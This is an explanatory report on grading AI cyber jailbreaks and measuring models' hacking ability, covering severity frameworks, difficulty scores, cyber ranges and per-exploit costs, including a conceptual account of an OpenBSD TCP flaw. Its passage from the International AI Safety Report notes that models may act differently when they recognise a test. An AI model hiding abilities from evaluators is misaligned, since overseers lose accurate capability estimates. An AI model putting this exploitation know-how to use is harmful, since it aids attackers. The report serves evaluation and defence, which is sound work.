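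Cost can still affect the rating indirectly. Mitchell reports that a technique can count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires, so a reviewer could treat a hundredfold saving as a capability gain. Needing retries also lowers a jailbreak's rating for ease of weaponization. But that axis measures human effort, and a script can retry unattended, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether 500 automatic retries make a jailbreak hard to use.

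None of the axes covers the defender's workload. A jailbreak that helps attackers find 300 flaws in a project with two volunteer maintainers gets the same score as one that helps them find 300 flaws in a product with a large security team, although the volunteers may need years to fix them all. Anthropic's scale allows a higher level when the jailbreak itself has no quick fix, but it leaves out the time needed to repair the software that attackers can now break into.

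### Who should do the grading?

Security researchers have generally welcomed a published scale. Chema Alonso, in El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), points out that many jailbreak papers test techniques only against fixed sets of prompts and forbidden categories. The success rate on such a set measures how often a technique gets an answer, but not whether the answer is useful, which capability gain is meant to measure.

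The main objection to CJS is that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, support the scale and want other developers to join the work. But they complain that developers often grade against unpublished criteria and have a reason to grade low, because they like to advertise that their models withstand attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and he reports that developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity.

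Publishing the criteria solves the secrecy problem, at least for hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the override would appear in published statistics. This would close the loophole in the raise-only rule, since outsiders could see how often a developer's scores were lower than an expert's. Eventually, they want a separate organisation to receive and grade reports for all developers.

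Outside researchers who think a rating is too low can already say so publicly. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. It pays nothing for them, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish it later, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks doesn't let researchers publish without the company's consent.

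Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, by the security writer Chris Hughes, draws lessons from the history of vulnerability scoring. CVSS gave everyone a common language, but organisations then misused it to decide what to fix first. EPSS added the likelihood of attack, KEV added confirmed attacks, and SSVC added the deciding organisation's circumstances. Hughes concludes that no single score was ever enough and expects the same to be true for jailbreaks.

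Two of the CJS axes, ease of weaponization and discoverability, are rough guides to how likely a jailbreak is to be used. But both are a reviewer's estimates, and no axis records whether criminals are actually using the jailbreak. A public technique that nobody uses can get the same score as one that appears in attacks every day, unless a reviewer raises the second score. Anthropic does mention active use in its description of the most severe class, giving the example of a jailbreak that is causing devastating damage to power grids or banks. Confirmed use would be easy to add to the scale itself, since CISA already records it for software flaws in KEV.

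Hughes also wants the rating to reflect where the model is running, because the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. This is a good point about the risk to a company that deploys a model, but it applies less to the situation that led to CJS, in which the attacker is a customer who uses the model directly to target somebody else. The two risks probably need separate ratings. Hughes doubts that most companies would do the extra work, since few ever adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances.

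His last concern is that a scale AI developers maintain for their own models invites the same distrust as a vendor's severity score for a flaw in its own product. He would prefer that an existing standards group maintain it, ideally the OWASP group developing AIVSS, the scoring system for flaws in AI systems. He is a founding member of AIVSS, as are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale to OWASP would involve other people without excluding the developers.

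### The Frontier Model Forum's version

After Anthropic published its draft, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and that the framework covers attempts to get past safeguards against hacking. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

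This scale too has four axes, each scored from 0 to 3: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The baseline for capability gain also changes with what attackers can already get elsewhere. A jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic scores 0 on this axis if the attacker could buy an equally good attack on the black market, and higher if the model's attack is better. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring 0 can still be harmful, and says ordinary security practices and the platform's own rules should deal with it.

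The Forum gives capability gain more control over the result. If four ratings from 0 to 3 were simply added, a jailbreak with a small capability gain (1) and 3s on everything else would total 10, while one with the largest gain (3) and 1s on everything else would total 6. Most people would want the second one fixed at least as quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should prevent the worst of these reversals. Anthropic's draft has a rule only for zero gain and leaves other cases to reviewers' discretion.

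A 3, the top score on the Forum's capability axis, means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. That is alarming if the model is very capable. But if the model is only slightly better than free tools, a jailbreak could remove every safeguard and still give attackers very little, so it could plausibly fit the descriptions of both a 3 and a score close to 0. Anthropic's draft avoids this problem by tying the top score to expert-level output with severe consequences.

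The only monetary cost in the Forum's framework is the cost of finding the jailbreak. Ease of discovery is rated zero if an attacker must spend heavily on running the model, needs privileged access or needs specialised infrastructure. None of the four axes directly measures what each exploit costs once the attacker has the technique. The closest is ease of deployment, which is rated highest for a jailbreak that a novice can use, with little effort, to automate an attack. The framework also omits the defender's workload.

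### Expected Harm

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, approach the problem from the other end, by estimating how likely someone is to carry out a threat once a model has helped. They define the expected harm of a model's answer as

$$\text{Expected Harm} = \text{Severity} \times \Pr(\text{Execution} \mid \text{Model response})$$

Severity is how much damage a user would do by following the answer successfully, from 1 (low) to 5 (catastrophic). The likelihood that anyone will do so falls as execution cost rises. Execution cost covers the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved, and runs from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). Taking the logarithm of severity times likelihood gives log severity plus log likelihood, which is roughly the form of CJS.

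The researchers used this measure to test whether models refuse the right requests. They had a language model (gpt-oss-120b) label harmful requests from Sorry-Bench, a standard test set, for severity and cost, and had people check a sample of the cost labels. They then measured how often a model complied. At any given level of severity, a well-calibrated model should refuse low-cost threats most often, because those are the ones people can act on.

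They found the opposite. When gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, received requests of severity 3, it complied with 34.4% of those at cost level 0, 6.9% at level 1, about 1% at each of levels 2 to 4, and none at level 5. (The published results include a level 0 as well as levels 1 to 5.) Harmful requests from real users mostly have low cost levels, averaging 1.35 and 1.13 in two large collections of conversations. The average in four common test sets is about 1.5 times as high. A model that does well on the test sets may therefore be weakest on the requests it receives most often.

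The team also looked for an explanation inside a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would refuse. In the last layer, the refusal signal was around 10 out of 100 for the mildest requests and around 80 for severe ones. The signal didn't rise steadily with cost. It was above 60 for the cheapest requests, in the low 40s for the middle levels and about 80 for the most expensive. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no usable internal representation of cost. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that refusal doesn't track cost in any orderly way, because a probe trained to detect refusal can't establish whether the model represents cost somewhere else.

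Expected Harm ratings depend heavily on the rule for converting cost to probability, and the definition requires only that probability fall as cost rises. For example, suppose one threat has severity 5 and cost 3, and another has severity 2 and cost 1. If probability is 1 divided by cost, they score 1.67 and 2, so the milder threat rates worse. If probability falls in equal steps from 1 at cost 1 to 0.2 at cost 5, they score 3 and 2, so the more severe threat rates worse. The severity scale also counts a catastrophic attack as only five times as severe as a trivial one. Under the first rule, a catastrophic attack that is very hard to carry out scores 1, the same as a trivial attack that is very easy.

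The requests in the study cover many kinds of harm, including violence and self-harm, so the compliance figures can't be applied to hacking. Ratings for hacking can still take into account the effort needed to carry out an attack. A model that describes a flaw leaves the attacker with a lot of work, while one that supplies a tested exploit leaves almost none. Expected Harm would rate the second answer higher, even though the flaw and its CVSS score are the same.

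It would also give a very different answer from CJS about Log4Shell today. Public tools make the attack cheap and the damage is severe, so expected harm is high. But those tools are just as cheap for an attacker who never speaks to the model. To isolate the model's contribution, the formula would have to subtract what would have happened anyway:

$$\text{Severity} \times \left[\Pr(\text{Execution} \mid \text{Response}) - \Pr(\text{Execution} \mid \text{No response})\right]$$

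Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of succeeding with the model's help and a 29% chance without it. With a severity of 5, the original formula gives 1.5 and the corrected one gives 0.05.

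## Can a model be rated by the hardest task it completes?

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. Testers usually measure that ability by giving the model increasingly difficult hacking tasks and noting where it starts to fail. Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which come from hacking competitions. The organisers plant a flaw in a program and hide a secret string, the "flag", behind it. Competitors solve the challenge by submitting the string.

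To say that a model "solves hard challenges", testers need a way to measure difficulty. Cybench, a widely used test set from Stanford, rates each challenge by how long the first team took to solve it in a human competition. But each new challenge must then be used in a competition before it can be rated, some competitions attract better teams than others, and an easy challenge can look hard if teams put it off. Having each challenge's author label it easy, medium or hard takes less work, but authors may apply those labels differently.

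### How SOLVE scores a challenge

Irregular, a company that works with AI developers and governments to test models' hacking abilities, tries to make such judgements comparable. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a system in which an evaluator who already knows the solution scores four components of a challenge from 0 to 10:

| Component | What the evaluator judges | What raises the score |
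|---|---|---|
| Code analysis | How hard the code is to read and understand | Long, compiled or deliberately obscured code |
| Vulnerability discovery | How hard the flaw is to spot in code the solver understands | A chain of flaws, or a flaw that depends on how several programs interact |
| Exploit development | How hard it is to turn the flaw into a working attack | Protections to bypass, or an attack that needs precise timing |
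| Expert knowledge | How much the solver must know beyond ordinary hacking | Specialist subjects such as cryptography |

A formula combines the four scores into an overall score that stays close to the highest. An average would mislead. For example, a challenge that needed rare skill in cryptography but was otherwise trivial might score 9 for expert knowledge and 1 for everything else. Its average would be 3, which counts as "easy", although hardly anyone could solve it.

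SOLVE uses the same score bands as CVSS, but it rates how hard a challenge is to solve, while CVSS rates how severe a flaw is. A newcomer should manage a challenge that scores below 4.0 on SOLVE. A score of 4.0 to 6.9 calls for an experienced researcher, 7.0 to 8.9 for an expert, and anything higher for one of the best. A flaw that gives a stranger full control of a server could score 9.8 on CVSS but 2 on SOLVE if it sat in 50 lines of readable code.

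SOLVE also rates a whole challenge, not a flaw alone. Irregular gives the example of Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Its difficulty depends on whether the solver has the source code or hints, and on whether the goal is to read a server's memory or take the server over. The evaluator also has to know what the flaw is, so SOLVE can't rate a search for a flaw that nobody has found yet. This is a serious gap, because searching for unknown flaws is one of the uses of AI that worries people most.

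Irregular calls SOLVE a framework for judgement and "not an objective score". It compared SOLVE scores with teams' results on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition with 2,073 registered teams. The scores accounted for 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in how fast the first team solved it, both on logarithmic scales. The number of teams and the first team's speed account for 88% of each other's variation, so no scoring system could be expected to do much better.

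That is a good result for a method that needs no competition, but Irregular chose and scored the challenges itself after the competition ended. Irregular also acknowledges that experts may score the same challenge differently, and that what is hard for a person may not be hard for a model.

### From single challenges to whole operations

To break into an organisation, an intruder usually needs more than an exploit. They also have to learn how the network is laid out, avoid detection, and carry out a plan over many steps. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the scoring to such operations. It keeps vulnerability research and exploit development, and adds reconnaissance, operational security (staying hidden), social engineering (tricking people) and planning.

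Evaluators divide an operation into steps and score each step on every capability except planning. Written guidelines match scores to examples. On one of the three scales for reconnaissance, a step scores 0 if the tester supplies the target's exact address, and 3 if the attacker has to search a compromised machine's shared folders and settings files for stored passwords. It scores 10 if the target is working to thwart reconnaissance.

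The scores for a step, $c_1$ to $c_n$, combine like this:

$$\text{Step score} = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

Because the formula adds exponentials, the largest score dominates. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security comes out at 3.2, and one with two scores of 3.0 comes out at 3.7. Subtracting $n-1$ stops capabilities that score zero from adding anything, since $e^0$ is 1. The same formula then combines the steps into a total for the operation, and planning adds up to two points:

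$$\text{SOLVE+} = \frac{\text{planning}}{5} + \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of each step, and $n$ is now the number of steps.

Irregular's worked example imitates APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It follows a ten-step script from MITRE, an American non-profit. A user opens a malicious file, and the attacker copies whatever data it can reach. If the victim looks valuable, the attacker installs software that is harder to detect, raises its privileges, steals passwords and uses them to enter a second machine.

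The hardest of the ten steps, moving to the second machine, scores 3.4, so every step is rated "easy". Collecting and sending out the first machine's data scores 3.0. Collecting data on the second machine scores only 0.8, most of it for staying hidden. The operation as a whole scores 5.4, which is in the medium band. The other nine steps add about 1.2 points to the hardest step's score, and planning, which scores 4.2, adds 0.84.

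A long chain of easy steps can reasonably count as harder than any one of them, because the attacker can go wrong at each. But the total also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the operation. Ten steps that each score 3.0 total 5.3 before planning is counted, which is more than a single step that scores 5.0. Yet a patient newcomer might complete the ten easy steps and be unable to do the hard one. Irregular therefore treats the total as a coarse measure and recommends reading it alongside the scores for each step.

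Irregular uses SOLVE+ to score CyScenarioBench, its own set of multi-stage attacks. It scores the steps before any model attempts them, so that testers can see which capability a model lacked when it got stuck. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so a rating based only on that count would make the test look almost finished, even though about four in ten attempts failed.

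Irregular also tested both models on FrontierCyber, 226 challenges that use current software and devices with no planted flaws. The testers have to predict each challenge's difficulty without a set solution to examine.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | GPT-6 Astra solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about as well on hard challenges as on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Chance may explain some of this, but on a well-ordered difficulty scale, success rates would fall as difficulty rose. Rating the models by the hardest band in which they solved a challenge would also give both the same rating, "hard", even though Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34.

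### Difficulty in hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's cyber time horizon is the length of task it completes with a set reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need rather than how long the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets the reliability at 80% and gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a horizon of 16 minutes.

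To find a model's horizon, AISI assigns each task in its "narrow" suite the time an expert would need to complete it. The suite tests separate skills, such as attacking websites and working out what a compiled program does. AISI has timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs the model on every task and calculates how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

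Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. If the model succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks (odds of 1 to 1), its odds are 2 to 1 on half-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on 15-minute tasks. Its horizon is therefore an hour at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%, so horizons are directly comparable only at the same reliability.

AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing almost sixfold a year. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off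 jump or the start of a faster trend.

Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks from the results of METR, a non-profit that developed the time-horizon method. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The best models in that study had a horizon of about three hours, but at 50% reliability.

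The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. If AISI's experts had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. An error that affected only the long tasks would distort both, and AISI has the fewest human timings for those tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours.

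Mythos Preview completed all six tasks every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI keeps the limit because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

The time a task takes is also different from the expertise it requires. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of its attempts at AISI's expert-level tasks. The test settings may have differed, but if a model fails more than a quarter of expert-level attempts and almost never fails the longest tasks, something other than length probably makes tasks difficult for it.

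### The Last Ones

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. Each run may use up to 100 million tokens.

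| Model | Complete runs | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later reported as 3 of 10 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | |

In AISI's first Mythos Preview result, published in April 2026, a model finished the range for the first time. The newer version also finished a second range, an industrial control system called "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts.

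Ten runs are too few to rank models that are close together. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three runs or fewer about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time, so the difference between three and six could easily be luck. The average number of steps completed uses more of the information in each run, but steps differ in difficulty. A model that gains six steps may have got past one hard obstacle and then five easy ones.

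A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. AISI estimates the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best models of its time. AISI based these costs on the developers' advertised prices, and actual costs may differ.

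### Zero Energy

By December 2026, two models had solved a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as a network with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

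Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models started without a login and had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. The testers told them only the objective.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
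| Median time | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of a success | | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

When a test range has no planted route, a success is more impressive but a failure is harder to interpret. Until a model got through, AISI couldn't be sure that a way through existed, so a score of zero might have meant that the network was secure rather than that the model was weak. Sol's zero is stronger evidence of its limits now that the Astra models have shown the range is solvable.

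Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. They could fake connections from inside the network and reach protected machines without first breaking into an outer one. AISI had also switched off a Windows protection for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. Automated security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders. AISI plans to fix the error and test the simulation from starting points both outside and inside the network.

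### Why scores run too high or too low

A capture-the-flag challenge reveals that there is a flaw to find and when the search has succeeded, which a real attacker doesn't know. It also has no penalty for false alarms, so a model can pursue 50 wrong ideas and still get full marks by submitting the right string. When Mythos Preview scanned curl, there was no flag, and the maintainer had to weed out the false alarms.

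Most ranges also lack defenders, and AISI's earlier ones don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. They therefore don't test how well a model evades detection, a skill that seems to be improving slowly. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, up from 51%. A range without defenders overrates a model that can break in but would probably get caught.

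Old vulnerabilities can also inflate scores, because a model's training data may include descriptions of them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, reports that Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The drop could mean that Astra had memorized published exploits, or that the rebuilt test is harder, which was the purpose of rebuilding it.

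Other features of testing lower scores. AISI gives models a simple harness, the software that supplies a model with tools and runs its attempts. It expects that better harnesses and larger budgets would bring more success, and that human guidance could help too. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin claims his firm's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, through extra training and human expertise. Slater sells such agents, but his claim fits AISI's experience that a model's first score is rarely its best. Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones improved without a new model release, because AISI received a newer version of the same model.

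Some models refuse tasks they could do. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined AISI's tasks, and AISI got round this by asking again. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Testers need to rule out such explanations before they treat a failure as evidence of inability.

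Models have outgrown some tests. According to Irregular, the best models' success rate on Cybench rose from single digits to nearly 100% in about two years. On CyberGym, a large set of vulnerability tasks, most models made a similar gain in 18 months. If two models both score 100%, the test gives a minimum for what each can do, but it can't show which is better or how much harder a task either could complete.

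### Does the test fit the threat?

Whether these flaws matter depends on what the tester wants to know. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), from the European Commission's AI Office and elsewhere, offer a way to decide. They start from the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to test for serious risks. Under EU law, such a requirement has to be proportionate, so the test must give useful information without imposing an excessive burden.

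They suggest that, to produce useful information, a test should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in ability, specific to the risk in question, and scientifically rigorous. Regulators should then ask whether a less burdensome test would be equally informative, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the information.

Their case study applies this to a malicious person who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three tests they compare, shows the model the passages of code where flaws have been inserted. A model that fails even then is unlikely to succeed without this help, so failure is informative, but success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to how security professionals work and costs more to set up. CyberGym appears to be the most expensive, but it covers many more vulnerabilities,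 which makes its results statistically stronger.

Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could begin with the test that takes fewer resources and require a more demanding one only if the model passes or other warning signs appear. This is sensible, provided the first test brings out the model's full ability. Otherwise, a poor harness or a refusal could end the process too early.

The comparison also went out of date quickly. In February 2026 the paper rated CyberGym the most sensitive of the three. If most models now score near the top, as Irregular reports, CyberGym no longer meets the sensitivity criterion for the best models. A regulator would have to check sensitivity again for each new generation of models.

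The Last Ones would be a poor choice for the same scenario, which involves searching open-source code for new flaws, because it tests whether a model can move through a company network. FrontierCyber fits much better. In that test, GPT-6 Astra found an unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database and wrote an exploit that ran commands on the server.

The Last Ones is the better test for a different scenario, in which an intruder with a foothold tries to take over a small company. The lack of defenders may even be realistic there, since many small companies have nobody watching their networks at night. For a bank with a full-time security team, the same omission would make the result nearly useless. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes a similar distinction after Zero Energy. He thinks it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some share of British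 companies' networks on their own, but says the test doesn't show that they could evade a capable security team.

### What the hardest task leaves out

Completing a hard task proves that a model can do it, at least under the conditions of the test. Developers and governments need to know this when they decide whether a model requires stronger safeguards. Irregular also treats the difficulty of a completed step as an estimate of uplift, which is what a user can do with the model that they couldn't do without it. If a novice's model completes an expert-level step, the novice has in effect gained an expert for that step. This interpretation is fair when the model works alone and reliably, but it overestimates uplift when the testers' own skill in setting up the harness contributed to the result.

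The hardest task a model completes depends partly on how many attempts the testers allow. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a hard challenge on each attempt. In ten attempts it would probably fail every time, but in 200 it would almost certainly succeed at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%). Its rating would rise even though its ability had not changed. Testers therefore need to report the number of attempts and the success rate along with the rating.

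Models that solve a task every time can still differ in cost. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so they tie on difficulty. At their median costs, $10,000 would pay for about 23 successes with GPT-6 Astra and 59 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Rating a model by its hardest task also leaves out how many flaws it finds. The answer to Zero Energy is a single password, so a model that finds one route to it scores the same as a model that finds ten.

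## How much searching and money does each success take?

A model that finds a flaw once in 100 attempts is still useful to anyone who can afford 100 attempts. To compare it with other models, a tester needs to know how often an attempt succeeds and what each attempt costs, including failed ones.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the odds of the next one. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

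$$\Pr(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The average number of attempts up to the first success, N, also depends only on p. The searcher always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves them back where they started. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. If each attempt costs c, then

$$\text{Expected cost of the first success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

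If each attempt costs $20 and has a 1% chance of success, the first success costs $2,000 on average, but the actual cost varies widely. A $2,000 budget covers 100 attempts, which give a 63% chance of at least one success. Half of all searches would succeed within 69 attempts ($1,380), but a 95% chance of success requires a budget for 299 attempts ($5,980).

The price of an attempt comes mostly from tokens. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, write the cost of generating candidates as

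$$C_G = q\,(T_{in}\,r_{in} + T_{out}\,r_{out}) + C_{tools}$$

Here q is the number of runs, the two T terms are the average numbers of tokens the model reads and writes per run, and the two r terms are the prices per token. The last term is the cost of everything else, such as the computers that build and run the target software. At the listed prices for Claude Opus 4.6, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a run in which the model read three million tokens and wrote 200,000 would cost $20, not counting tools.

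### Some targets never yield

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that in one program out of every ten, each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, and that the model can never find one in the other nine. The average success rate is still 1%. One attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen programs gives a 63% chance of at least one success, as before. If all 100 attempts go to a single randomly chosen program, the chance is only about 10%, because the model probably can't find a flaw in that program.

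Each failure therefore makes it less likely that the program is one of the promising ones. After 22 failures on the same program, that chance has dropped from 10% to about 1%. The next attempt has roughly a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding, and the expected price of a success has risen from $2,000 to about $18,500. A searcher should usually switch to another program well before that, unless setting one up is expensive.

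Repeated attempts can also find the same flaw. If 50 of 100 attempts succeed but all 50 find the same flaw, the cost per distinct flaw is 50 times the cost per successful attempt.

Choosing good targets raises p before the search begins. In a 2025 conference talk, the security researcher Caleb Gross described a tool that has a language model rank about ten items at a time, then shuffles the items and repeats until the best ones stand out. He used it to rank some 2,700 popular code repositories and about 3,000 parts of the Linux kernel by how promising they looked for vulnerability research. He judged the rankings mainly by whether they matched what he would have picked, so they don't show how much the tool lowers the cost of finding a flaw.

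### The OpenBSD search

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then work on different files, starting with the most promising, and each can run the software to test suspected bugs. A final copy checks whether each reported bug is real and important. Giving each copy its own file reduces duplicates and keeps the search from spending its whole budget on one unproductive part of the code.

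About 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. When data goes missing, the receiving computer reports which stretches arrived. OpenBSD, when sending data, keeps a list of the gaps, but it didn't check where a reported stretch began. An attacker could choose a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat one number as both below one limit and above a higher one. It would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crash.

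The run that found this flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. The cost per success depends on what counts as one:

| What counts as a success | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding | Several dozen (taken here as 40) | About $500 |
| The crash flaw, or one as serious | 1 | About $20,000 |

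The $500 figure may be low partly because it includes minor or mistaken findings. The $20,000 figure is based on only one success in 1,000 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about one in 40,000 to one in 180, which gives an expected cost per success of between $3,600 and $790,000. Anthropic also picked this flaw as one of three especially interesting examples, so a similar search of another well-tested system could easily do worse. Neither figure includes the wages of the people who built the harness or the contractors who check reports.

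The team spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs against FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and found several important vulnerabilities. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from turning any of them into a working exploit.

Even when every attempt fails, the failures can be used to estimate a minimum average cost per success. After n independent failures, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. If 3,000 attempts at $20 each had all failed to produce a remote Linux exploit, one would cost at least about $20,000 on average, and possibly far more. Yet the same model built nearly a dozen exploits that give full control of a Linux machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. A price for "an exploit in Linux" therefore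 means little unless we know what access the attacker starts with.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits, or about $2,000 each. Anthropic calls them crude because they worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections. The $2,000 excludes the cost of finding the flaws, though Anthropic estimates finding them is about ten times cheaper than exploiting them.

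Anthropic then turned the experiment into a standard test, giving each model five trials on each of 50 kinds of crash in SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials (72.4%) and gained partial control in 29 more. Opus 4.6 produced two exploits.

A model that costs more per attempt can cost less per success if it fails much less often. If the earlier $4,000 paid for 250 attempts, each attempt cost $16. Even if a Mythos Preview attempt cost five times as much, each success would cost about $110, compared with $2,000 for Opus 4.6.

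The 72.4% comes from a test in which every trial started from a known crash. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic designed and ran the test and that nobody has independently replicated it.

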